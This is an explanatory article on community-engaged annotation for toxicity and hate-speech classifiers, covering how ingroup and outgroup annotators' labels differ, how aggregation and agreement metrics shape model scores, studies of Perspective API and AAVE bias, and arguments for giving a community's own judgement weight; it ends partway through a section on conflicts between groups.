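# Annotation by members of marginalised groups: whose labels, and how many, are needed to judge how well a model works for them

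## What is community-engaged annotation, and why do labels decide how well a model scores?

In community-engaged annotation, researchers ask members of a social group to label texts that the group wrote, or that attack or describe it, in order to build or test a program that classifies speech. An annotator, or rater, assigns labels such as toxic or not, hateful or not, angry or sad. Many annotators are crowdworkers, whom a company pays to label batches of texts online, and researchers often know little about who they are. In UCLA's *Community Grounded Hate Speech Detection* project, by contrast, researchers set out to have members of Black communities both label posts and write new training examples. Other researchers change only who does the labelling. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, use the term "specialized rater pools" for groups of annotators who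 share a self-described identity.

An ingroup annotator identifies as a member of the group that a text targets or whose dialect it uses. An outgroup annotator does not belong to that group.

### How a classifier gets its score

Developers start with a sample of texts, often posts found by searching for offensive words. Several annotators then read each text and choose a label. One widely used collection of 24,783 tweets has labels from at least three crowdworkers for each tweet, and another of about 100,000 tweets has five labels for each.

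Aggregation then turns several people's labels into one, usually by majority vote or average. For Civil Comments, a large public set of online comments, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that most comments had three to ten raters, drawn from a pool of almost 9,000. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, its averaged label is 0.7. Developers treat the combined label, known as the reference label (often called the gold label), as the correct answer. They train the model on some of the labelled texts, then count how often its output matches the reference labels on the rest.

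A model's score measures its agreement with the annotators. If most of them misread a dialect, a model scores higher by repeating their misreading than by reading the dialect correctly.

Majority voting makes this more likely for small groups. African Americans were 13.4% of the US population in the figures Goyal and colleagues used to plan their study. If a project drew three annotators at random from that population for every post, about 65% of the trios would contain no African American, and only about 5% would contain at least two, enough to win a vote.

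Labels also depend on the definition annotators are given. Toxicity usually means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Swearing at a referee is toxic but is not hate speech. A claim that one race is worth less than another is hate speech even if it is politely worded. Researchers often measure hate speech with a tool built for toxicity, and this mismatch causes some of the errors they report.

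### One model, two sets of labels

Four measures recur in the research. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful according to the reference labels. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags.

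An invented example shows how much these numbers depend on the annotators. A model classifies 100 posts and flags 30 as harmful. Outgroup annotators label 30 of the 100 posts harmful, including 25 that the model flagged. Ingroup annotators label only 10 of the same 100 posts harmful, including 9 that the model flagged.

| | Outgroup labels | Ingroup labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 30 | 10 |
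| Harmful and flagged | 25 | 9 |
| Harmless but flagged | 5 | 21 |
| Harmful but missed | 5 | 1 |
| Precision | 25/30 = 83% | 9/30 = 30% |
| Recall | 25/30 = 83% | 9/10 = 90% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| False positive rate | 5/70 = 7% | 21/90 = 23% |

The same model on the same posts is a decent classifier when scored against the first set of labels, but according to the second set, seven in ten of the posts it flags are harmless. Recall is slightly higher with the second set, which is a reason to distrust any report that gives a single measure.

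Ingroup labels can also lower a model's measured recall. If the ingroup annotators agree with all 30 harmful labels and also recognise coded insults in 20 posts that the model did not flag, there are now 50 harmful posts. The model flagged 25 of them, so its recall drops from 83% to 50%. Real ingroup and outgroup annotators also differ in both directions, though in some studies they differ by less than in these examples.

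### Agreement between annotators

Researchers usually check how far annotators agree before they trust an aggregated label. Raw percentages flatter them. If 90% of posts are harmless, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 82% of posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

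kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an experiment in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), pairs of crowdworkers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. They agreed 74% of the time on whether it offended them personally, but kappa was only 0.30. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 54% for the first question and 63% for the second.

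Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which "maybe" is closer to "yes" than "no" is, so it is the more common choice when a dozen people each label part of a collection.

Neither score measures whether the labels are right. Ten outgroup annotators who all misread a dialect in the same way would have a perfect alpha. A low score is also hard to interpret, because careless work, vague instructions and sincere differences of opinion all lower it.

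### Perspective API

Many studies in this field test Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a piece of text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Each website decides how to use the scores. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes sites that warn commenters before they post, sort comments for human moderators, or publish anything that scores below a chosen threshold without review. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

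Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active only until December 31, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. It stopped accepting requests for access after February. Findings about Perspective will soon describe a discontinued service, but many of them are relevant to classifiers in general, and other programs use its training data and its definition of toxicity.

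Those findings also apply only to the model as it was when tested. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions, so false positive rates from 2019 and 2024 describe different models with the same name. In one comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite, a later version changed about 10,000 prompts in a standard test set from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

Perspective learned from human labels, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million training records for the version it describes. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. Outsiders can show that Perspective flags a dialect too often, but they cannot establish whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. The published definition covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions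 let annotators apply the label if either condition held.

Better annotators do not fix every failure. Early on, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, explains that the model had done well on its test set and that Jigsaw had already audited the human labels for accuracy. The problem was that most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. Those labels may well have been correct, since groups that are often attacked are often named in the attacks. Community annotators might have agreed with nearly all of them, and the model would then have learned the same bad association. The remedy in that case is to train on more harmless text that mentions the group.

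### Speech by a community and speech about it

A classifier can fail a community by wrongly flagging what its members write, typically because they use a dialect or a reclaimed slur. It can also miss harmful things that other people write about them.

Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the insulted group now use among themselves without contempt. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, describe them as markers of identity, solidarity and shared experience. The text alone often does not show whether a use is reclaimed or hostile. For this reason, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, had transgender and non-binary annotators label each post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. A program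 that receives only the text, such as Perspective, has to give both cases the same score.

Missed attacks tend to be implicit, such as stereotypes, sarcasm and coded phrases that contain no slur. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often five commercial moderation services missed hateful texts and wrongly flagged harmless ones during 2024. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implicit hate speech and harmless statements about minorities, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts with more explicit language, it missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 42.3%. Perspective would seem far too lenient if tested only on ToxiGen, and far too strict if tested only on HateXplain.

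Adjusting the threshold for removing posts, the usual remedy, cannot fix both errors. A website that lowers its threshold to catch more coded attacks will also remove more posts in dialect, while raising it to keep those posts lets more attacks through. The finding that a model "works badly for this community" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which error they mean, and the choice of texts in a test set can determine the result before any annotator has read them.

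The error rates depend on the labels in the four collections, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 audit. Two of them reread a sample of the services' supposed mistakes. For posts that Perspective had wrongly flagged according to the reference labels, 13% of the codes they assigned meant that the post was hateful after all, and another 11% meant that they were unsure. The two researchers did not set out to represent the groups under attack. Even so, a noticeable part of what such audits count as model error is probably disagreement about the label.

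### Two early studies

The study that researchers most often cite as the starting point, Waseem (2016), compared annotators by expertise. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets for racism and sexism, as did amateurs recruited without selection criteria. The amateurs labelled more of the tweets as hate speech. Goyal and colleagues read this as evidence for the value of lived experience, meaning knowledge gained from living in a social position. The study does not clearly support that reading, because activists differ from amateurs in training and politics as well as identity, and Waseem pooled the feminists and anti-racists in one group. Expert labels did not guarantee fairness either, since a classifier that later researchers trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in White-aligned language.

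Sap and colleagues asked the same question about dialect. For each tweet in the two collections mentioned earlier, they used its vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed dialect of English that is common among African Americans but not unique to them. In the smaller collection, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. They then trained a classifier on those labels. It matched the crowdworkers on 94.3% of AAVE tweets and 87.5% of White-aligned tweets, yet it called 46.3% of the inoffensive AAVE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned ones. Both results can hold because the crowdworkers had called nearly all the AAVE tweets offensive. The two AAVE figures together imply that at most about one in eight carried any other label. Perspective showed a similar pattern, giving "I saw him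 yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAVE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

To test whether the annotators were part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers label the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes, this could offend someone" for AAVE tweets 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% with the dialect note and 30.1% with the race instruction, so a line of context was enough to change many of the labels.

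The experiment does not show which labels were right. About 75% of the workers described themselves as White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The comparison of flagging rates between dialects also assumes, as Sap and colleagues state, that tweets are on average equally toxic in each dialect. They asked the workers to imagine a Black author, but did not recruit a separate group of AAVE speakers to say how the tweets read to them.

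## Do members of a targeted group label speech differently from other people?

They clearly do on some texts, but the average difference over a large collection is very small. The most direct evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, who recruited three non-overlapping pools of people to rate the same comments: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither.

### Three pools and 25,500 comments

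A contractor recruited the annotators in the United States, all aged 18 to 35. Candidates needed 75% on a screening test, and the contractor kept the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions about the two groups from the test to avoid teaching anyone a correct answer. But everyone who passed could apply Jigsaw's definitions, so the annotator pools may be more alike than the communities they came from.

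The texts were news comments from Civil Comments. A third mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, giving 15 ratings per comment and 382,500 in all. Annotators rated toxicity as −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) or 1 (not toxic). They also judged whether each comment was an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat.

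For each comment, the researchers compared a community pool's average toxicity rating with the control pool's. The averages were at least a point apart on 12.4% of comments for the African American pool and 12.5% for the LGBTQ pool. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal.

Identity may not explain all of the 12% of comments on which the two pools differed by a point or more, because two pools of five people will sometimes differ that much by luck. If everyone had an even chance of rating a comment −1 or 1, two groups of five would differ by at least a point 11% of the time. If only one person in ten found the comment toxic, this would fall to 1%. Most of the comments were mild (70% had scored below 0.6 on Perspective), so luck probably doesn't explain the whole 12%. Goyal and colleagues don't estimate how often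 luck would produce such gaps in their data, so we can't tell how much of the 12% is due to identity.

The 71% of contested comments that mention one of the groups is only slightly above the share in the whole collection, which was two-thirds by design. The low share among comments with equal averages is more striking. Comments about race and sexuality may simply divide everyone more, including people within a single pool.

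Individual comments show more clearly how identity can affect labels. One remarked that a news story had failed to mention, surely by "oversight", that a killer was Black and his victims White. Every African American annotator who rated it called it toxic, and no control annotator did. Every LGBTQ annotator, and no control annotator, objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. Four in five control annotators called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. In each case, the control annotators either missed an insinuation or mistook sympathy for an attack. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the hundred comments with the widest gaps between groups because their themes were close to the annotators' identities, so the examples cannot show how common the pattern is.

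Across the whole collection, community pools rated comments more toxic than the control pool did about as often as they rated them less toxic. Among comments where the average ratings differed by at least a point, the control pool's average was somewhat more often the one on the toxic side, at 7.2% of comments against 4.5% for the African American pool (apparently as shares of the whole collection). The direction can also depend on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outgroup annotators gave lower toxicity ratings than ingroup annotators to content about Asians, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A developer therefore could not reproduce a community's labels by making a model uniformly stricter or more lenient.

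### Why a significant difference can be tiny

When one group rates some comments as more toxic than another group does, and others as less toxic, the differences largely cancel in an average. Goyal and colleagues measured the remaining difference with odds ratios. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, where odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If LGBTQ annotators call 20% of comments toxic, their odds are 0.25 and the control pool's are 0.25 × 0.957 = 0.239, which is a probability of 19.3%. The control pool would give about seven fewer toxic ratings per thousand.

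This difference is still statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.939 to 0.976, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Each pool supplied 127,500 ratings. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference in the example would be about 0.16 percentage points, and a gap of 0.7 points would be easy to detect. With 500 ratings per pool, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the same gap would be too small to detect.

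The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the community pool's odds. A value below 1 means the control pool used the label less often.

| Label | Against African American pool | Against LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

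The African American and control pools' average toxicity ratings do not differ significantly, even though the two pools were a point or more apart on as many comments as the LGBTQ and control pools were. The control pool saw slightly more insults than the African American pool, the reverse of the usual direction. Threats have the most extreme ratios but hardly affect the totals. If African American annotators saw a threat in 1% of comments, a ratio of 0.714 would mean the control pool saw one in 0.7%.

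### Models trained on each pool

Goyal and colleagues then trained one copy of BERT on each of the three pools' labels. BERT is a language model that developers often adapt for classification. They rated the models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
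|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The LGBTQ model was the best of the three on the synthetic sentences and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, but the worst on Civil Comments. The African American model was the worst on the first two and the best on Civil Comments.

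The researchers conclude that a model trained on a small set of labels from a specialised pool can outperform one trained on a much larger set of ordinary labels. Only the HateCheck results support this, and the control model also beat Perspective on that test, so community labels cannot be the main reason Perspective did worse. A likelier reason is that HateCheck tests for hate speech, while Perspective was trained to detect toxicity.

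None of the established test sets has reference labels from specialised pools, so a model that had learned a community's judgement perfectly would lose points wherever the community disagreed with the test sets' labels. Goyal and colleagues partly acknowledge this deeper problem with the comparison.

A narrower, more informative test on the synthetic sentences measures whether a model ranks toxic sentences without a given identity term above harmless sentences that contain it. The LGBTQ model did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American model did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer", so training on one marginalised group's labels can make a model worse on terms for another.

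### The topic of the text and the beliefs of the annotator

Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, compared how White and non-White annotators rated a fairly small set of tweets. Their ratings differed, especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. "Non-White" is a crude category because it combines Black people, whom anti-Black speech attacks, with members of other minorities, who may read that speech quite differently.

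Race may also be a proxy for other characteristics, such as attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAVE, and five contained swearing but were neither anti-Black nor in AAVE. The participants also completed questionnaires on seven attitudes, including support for unrestricted speech, respect for tradition, and racist beliefs. The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

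People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which means that about 26% of the variation in ratings was associated with these scores. Black participants found the posts more offensive than White participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). That gap is 0.30 standard deviations, which would account for only about 2% of the variation even with equal numbers of Black and White participants. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

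White annotators did not find the AAVE posts more offensive, though Sap and colleagues had expected them to. Conservatives and people who scored higher for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with correlations below 0.1. The result for White annotators is weak evidence that race makes no difference, because it comes from five posts without swearing and roughly 80 Black participants.

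A second study by the same team came closer to ordinary annotation. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each of 571 posts, some of which contained slurs. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the association was much weaker. Conservatives rated AAVE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and this difference was largest for posts that contained the n-word in the form reclaimed by Black speakers.

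Some of the attitudes that Sap and colleagues measured correlate strongly with demographics, so two groups may label speech differently because a certain belief is more common in one of them. But their results suggest that annotators chosen by race alone can still differ greatly in the attitudes that influence their labels.

### Can a demographic category predict one person's labels?

Most attempts to predict annotators' labels better by using their race, gender and age as well as the text have had poor results. If identity had a strong and uniform effect, this extra information would make the predictions more accurate.

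Several studies use POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) built in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* with annotators who matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian annotators rating the same comment, Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher on average, White annotators 0.10 lower, and Hispanic annotators 0.41 lower. Combining all non-White annotators into one group would have hidden most of these differences. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

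Pei and Jurgens concluded that background matters, but they measured group averages and did not test how well background predicts an individual's ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in ten datasets is associated with the annotators' known characteristics. The share ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. For offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, it was 2.9%. Differences between the texts accounted for another 29%, and the remaining 68% was unexplained. For comparison, a similar analysis of a 2012 election survey explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes.

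These percentages understate group effects that vary from text to text. In Hu and Collier's regression, belonging to a group moves a person's ratings by the same amount on every text. If a group finds some texts more offensive than other people do and other texts less so, as the rater pools in Goyal and colleagues' study did, the differences cancel out and the regression shows almost no effect.

Even the average differences between groups may be unreliable. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN with a model that gave each annotator a personal baseline. No average difference between demographic groups remained, either in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. POPQUORN's 262 annotators rated about 50 comments each, and if the sample mirrored the US population, only about 35 of them were Black. A few unusually strict people among those 35 could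 make the whole group look strict. However, the method deliberately shrinks small effects towards zero, so it may also have removed some real differences.

The same caution applies to Goyal and colleagues' odds ratios, because their regression had too few terms to give each annotator a baseline. The effects that remained in Maurer and colleagues' analysis included combinations of annotator and text characteristics. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

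Machine learning experiments lead to a similar conclusion. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 annotators, with a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions, and it worked no better than grouping people at random. They did not test race, and the comments were a broad mixture. The researchers expect group information to help more when the texts often refer to the groups in question.

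The 2023 model already had each person's labels for other comments, so its results leave open whether demographics help predict the labels of someone new. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3, an openly available language model, and 147,297 labels from five datasets. For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. For annotators with no labels in the training data, demographic information barely improved the predictions.

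The gains had come mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, so the model had used the profile to identify individuals. However, *When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings while identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in data or model design may explain the conflicting results.

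### How both findings can be true

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that each member of a group behaves like the group's average. For example, White annotators may be more likely on average to call AAVE toxic, even though many individual White annotators are not. Members of the targeted group also differ from one another, often considerably.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, express this by splitting each label into parts:

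label = baseline for the text + shift for the annotator's group on that text + personal remainder

The personal remainder is large but averages zero. Averaging the labels of n people reduces its variance from σ² to σ²/n but does not change a shift that the whole group shares. A group effect that is nearly invisible in one person's labels can therefore be clear in the average of many people's labels.

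An invented example with 100 texts shows how far apart the two results can be. Half of the annotators belong to the targeted group (the ingroup) and half do not (the outgroup). On 90 of the texts, 20% of each group say "harmful". The other ten texts attack the targeted group in coded language, and 70% of ingroup annotators call them harmful, compared with 40% of outgroup annotators.

Someone who knows these percentages can guess 77.5% of individual labels correctly without knowing the annotator's identity, and 78.5% when they know it. Membership explains only about 1% of the variation in labels within texts, but the groups differ greatly on the ten coded attacks. On those texts, a majority of nine ingroup annotators would say "harmful" about 90% of the time, compared with about 27% for a majority of nine outgroup annotators. A test of whether a model detects coded attacks would therefore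 have very different reference labels depending on which group provided them.

Real data also show that demographics have small effects on individual labels and that these effects are clearer in group averages. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Giving annotators' profiles to language models that were not trained for the task raised F1 for individual labels from 0.410 to 0.426 at best, and reduced the squared error in predicting a group's average from 0.263 to 0.230 at best. With models trained for the task, the profiles did not raise F1 but still reduced the squared error.

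The poor results for individual prediction are therefore a good reason not to infer a person's labels from demographic details on a form. They are only weak evidence that a community's collective judgement matches everyone else's. Most of these results come from general collections of comments, in which few texts concern the annotators' own groups. The comments that split annotators into opposing camps provide a more suitable test. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that these splits were linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined.

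Matching annotators to texts does not guarantee different labels either. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender that they expected people with direct experience to read differently. The 52 annotators recruited for such experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than the other 52 did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly.

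## Why should a community's own judgement be the standard?

When ingroup and outgroup annotators disagree about a post, the disagreement alone does not show whose label a model should be scored against. There are three main arguments for preferring the ingroup's label: members know things that outsiders don't, members suffer most from the model's mistakes, and the usual ways of combining labels give small groups too little influence. People often treat these as one argument, but they support different conclusions, and an objection can refute one without affecting the others.

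### Members know what the words mean

The argument from knowledge is that community members recognise coded insults, dialect and playful language that outsiders misread. Someone who speaks AAVE can better judge what an AAVE sentence means than someone who doesn't, just as a French speaker can better judge French.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compares lived experience to the work experience that qualifies a doctor to label medical images. It cites a project that looked for signs of coming violence in Twitter images linked to gang-involved young people in Chicago. Annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work, even though the students had trained for the task. The difference suggests that training is a poor substitute for local knowledge, though it doesn't prove that the community annotators were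 right.

Background knowledge can also mislead. Díaz and colleagues mention that medical experts are more likely than laypeople to say wrongly that a text states a medical relation, because they already know the relation is true. Similarly, someone who has often heard a phrase used as an insult may read an innocent use of it as an insult.

Researchers who want a more general argument usually turn to standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy about how social position affects what people can know. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that the activities of people at the top of a society limit what they can understand about it. Collins (1989), in *The Social Construction of Black Feminist Thought*, quotes a domestic worker who made the same point by saying that people who eat dinners they never cook might start to think a good fairy made them.

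Harding argues that when different scientists repeat an experiment, their results can reveal values on which they differ, but not an assumption they all share. Agreement scores in annotation have the same weakness, because they stay high when every annotator misreads a dialect in the same way. This is a good reason to include annotators with a different background.

Lived experience of oppression is not by itself a reason to defer to a community's judgement. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) cites a book by Harding for the view that only people with relevant lived experience can recognise subtle abuse. Harding's later essay, from 1993, is more modest. It rejects the idea that oppressed people have a unique ability to produce knowledge, and points out that Hegel analysed slavery from the slave's position without being a slave. She argues that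 researchers can draw better questions from marginalised lives, but that the answers may lie elsewhere.

Haraway (1988) is similarly cautious in *Situated Knowledges*. She criticises the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. The term fairly describes a reference label with no record of who produced it. Haraway prefers the viewpoints of subjugated people because they are less likely to encourage this pretence, but she warns against romanticising them. She also calls relativism a god trick, so her essay does not support the idea that every annotator's reading is equally good.

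Another philosophical argument is about how people treat what members tell them. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) defines this injustice as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. A project manager who dismisses a Black annotator's labels as oversensitive because of a stereotype would be a clear case.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a confusion between two senses of "biased" that makes it easy to dismiss annotators who disagree with the rest. Annotators are statistically biased if their labels are far from the correct value, and socially biased if they are prejudiced. If developers treat the average label as correct, the one annotator who spots a coded insult will count as statistically biased. The developers may then conclude that this annotator is prejudiced or careless, when in fact the average label is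 wrong.

Fricker's concept fits majority voting less well. In an interview, Fricker and Law discuss the most severe form of testimonial injustice, in which a person's word does not register with the hearer at all. An outvoted label is similarly disregarded, but a program that counts votes has no prejudice, and McWilliams notes in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker considers these injustices culpable. The remedy is also limited, because giving members the credibility that the evidence warrants may not mean giving them the final say.

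### Members live with the errors

Fleisig and colleagues point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and that averaged labels do not reflect this. The argument from stake is that the people harmed by a model's errors should help decide what counts as an error.

The case for relying on a community's own judgement is strongest when the question is one of priority. Suppose that at one threshold a model removes 20 harmless posts in a dialect and misses 10 attacks on the dialect's speakers, while at a higher threshold it removes 5 harmless posts and misses 30 attacks. Even perfect labels can't settle which threshold is better. The people whose posts would be removed and who would be attacked have an obvious claim to be asked which they prefer.

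Having a lot to lose doesn't make anyone more accurate. A patient has the largest stake in a diagnosis but still needs a doctor to make it. Other people have stakes too, including people whose posts a model wrongly removes.

Stakes can also influence labels unintentionally. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit had certain features and others judged whether it broke a dress code banning those features. Annotators were less likely to report a violation than to report the banned features themselves, presumably because they had the penalty in mind. If a project doesn't explain what happens to flagged posts, annotators have to guess, and people whose own posts have been deleted may guess differently from others. Fleisig and colleagues recommend telling annotators what the labels are for and whether the system will be used to punish anyone.

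### Small groups lose votes

Recruiting members achieves little if majority voting then discards their labels. African Americans would have about a 5% chance of being the majority among three annotators drawn at random from the US population. That chance falls to 2% with five annotators and 0.3% with nine, because a larger panel resembles the population more closely.

Averaging preserves little of the group's view. If every African American annotator calls a post toxic and nobody else does, its average score from a large representative panel will be about 0.13.

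*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, distinguishes *niti*, justice as correct procedure, from *nyaya*, justice as the removal of actual injustice. Giving every annotator one vote satisfies *niti*, but it can repeatedly produce the wrong label for posts about a small group.

A serious gap in the argument from representation is that it applies to any minority. Annotators who think racist abuse is harmless may also be a minority and be outvoted. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, accept that not every minority position deserves to be preserved. A developer needs the argument from knowledge or the argument from stake to justify preferring Black annotators' view of an anti-Black post to the racists' view. Representation alone is only enough to justify including community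 members, keeping everyone's individual labels, and reporting a model's score separately for each group.

Fleisig and colleagues call research "perspectivist" if it treats differences between annotators as information rather than noise. They report that most perspectivist papers still test their models against averaged labels. One reason is that a model usually has to give a single answer, and researchers lack other ways to score it.

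### A platform may already have a rule

A social media company can object that its moderators enforce a written policy, so a label is correct if it follows the policy, regardless of how any group of annotators feels about the post.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard vocabulary for this dispute. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their own judgement and treat the labels as a survey of beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, they ask people to apply one belief, set out in guidelines, and treat disagreement as a sign that the guidelines are inadequate or that someone has misapplied them. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they want each project to choose one, because otherwise its labels will neither survey opinion properly nor encode a consistent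 rule.

They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
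| Apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement, but detailed guidelines improved it greatly. Many datasets that look prescriptive may therefore contain personal opinions if their guidelines offer only a short definition. The improvement shows only that guidelines can get 20 people to apply the same belief, which need not be a good one. A rule that all AAVE is offensive might also produce excellent agreement. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the belief may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no say in the choice.

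I think the policy objection therefore succeeds against part of the case for ingroup labels.

It applies the arguments from stake and representation at an earlier stage, when members can help write the policy instead of overruling it post by post.

The argument from knowledge still applies when annotators label to a written policy. A policy that bans slurs but permits reclaimed ones only works if annotators can recognise a reclaimed slur. Even long guidelines have gaps (Facebook's ran to 300 pages in 2021), and annotators fill them with their own judgement, which is why Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators, including for prescriptive work. An auditor checking whether the policy itself treats a community fairly needs a standard other than the policy.

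### Members have prejudices, and groups conflict

Members of one marginalised group can still be prejudiced against another. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against bisexual, gay and lesbian people, while atheists and young adults underestimated hate against people with hearing or visual impairments. But whether a group underestimates hate depends on which labels count as correct. If those labels come from other annotators, the result may show statistical bias rather than prejudice.

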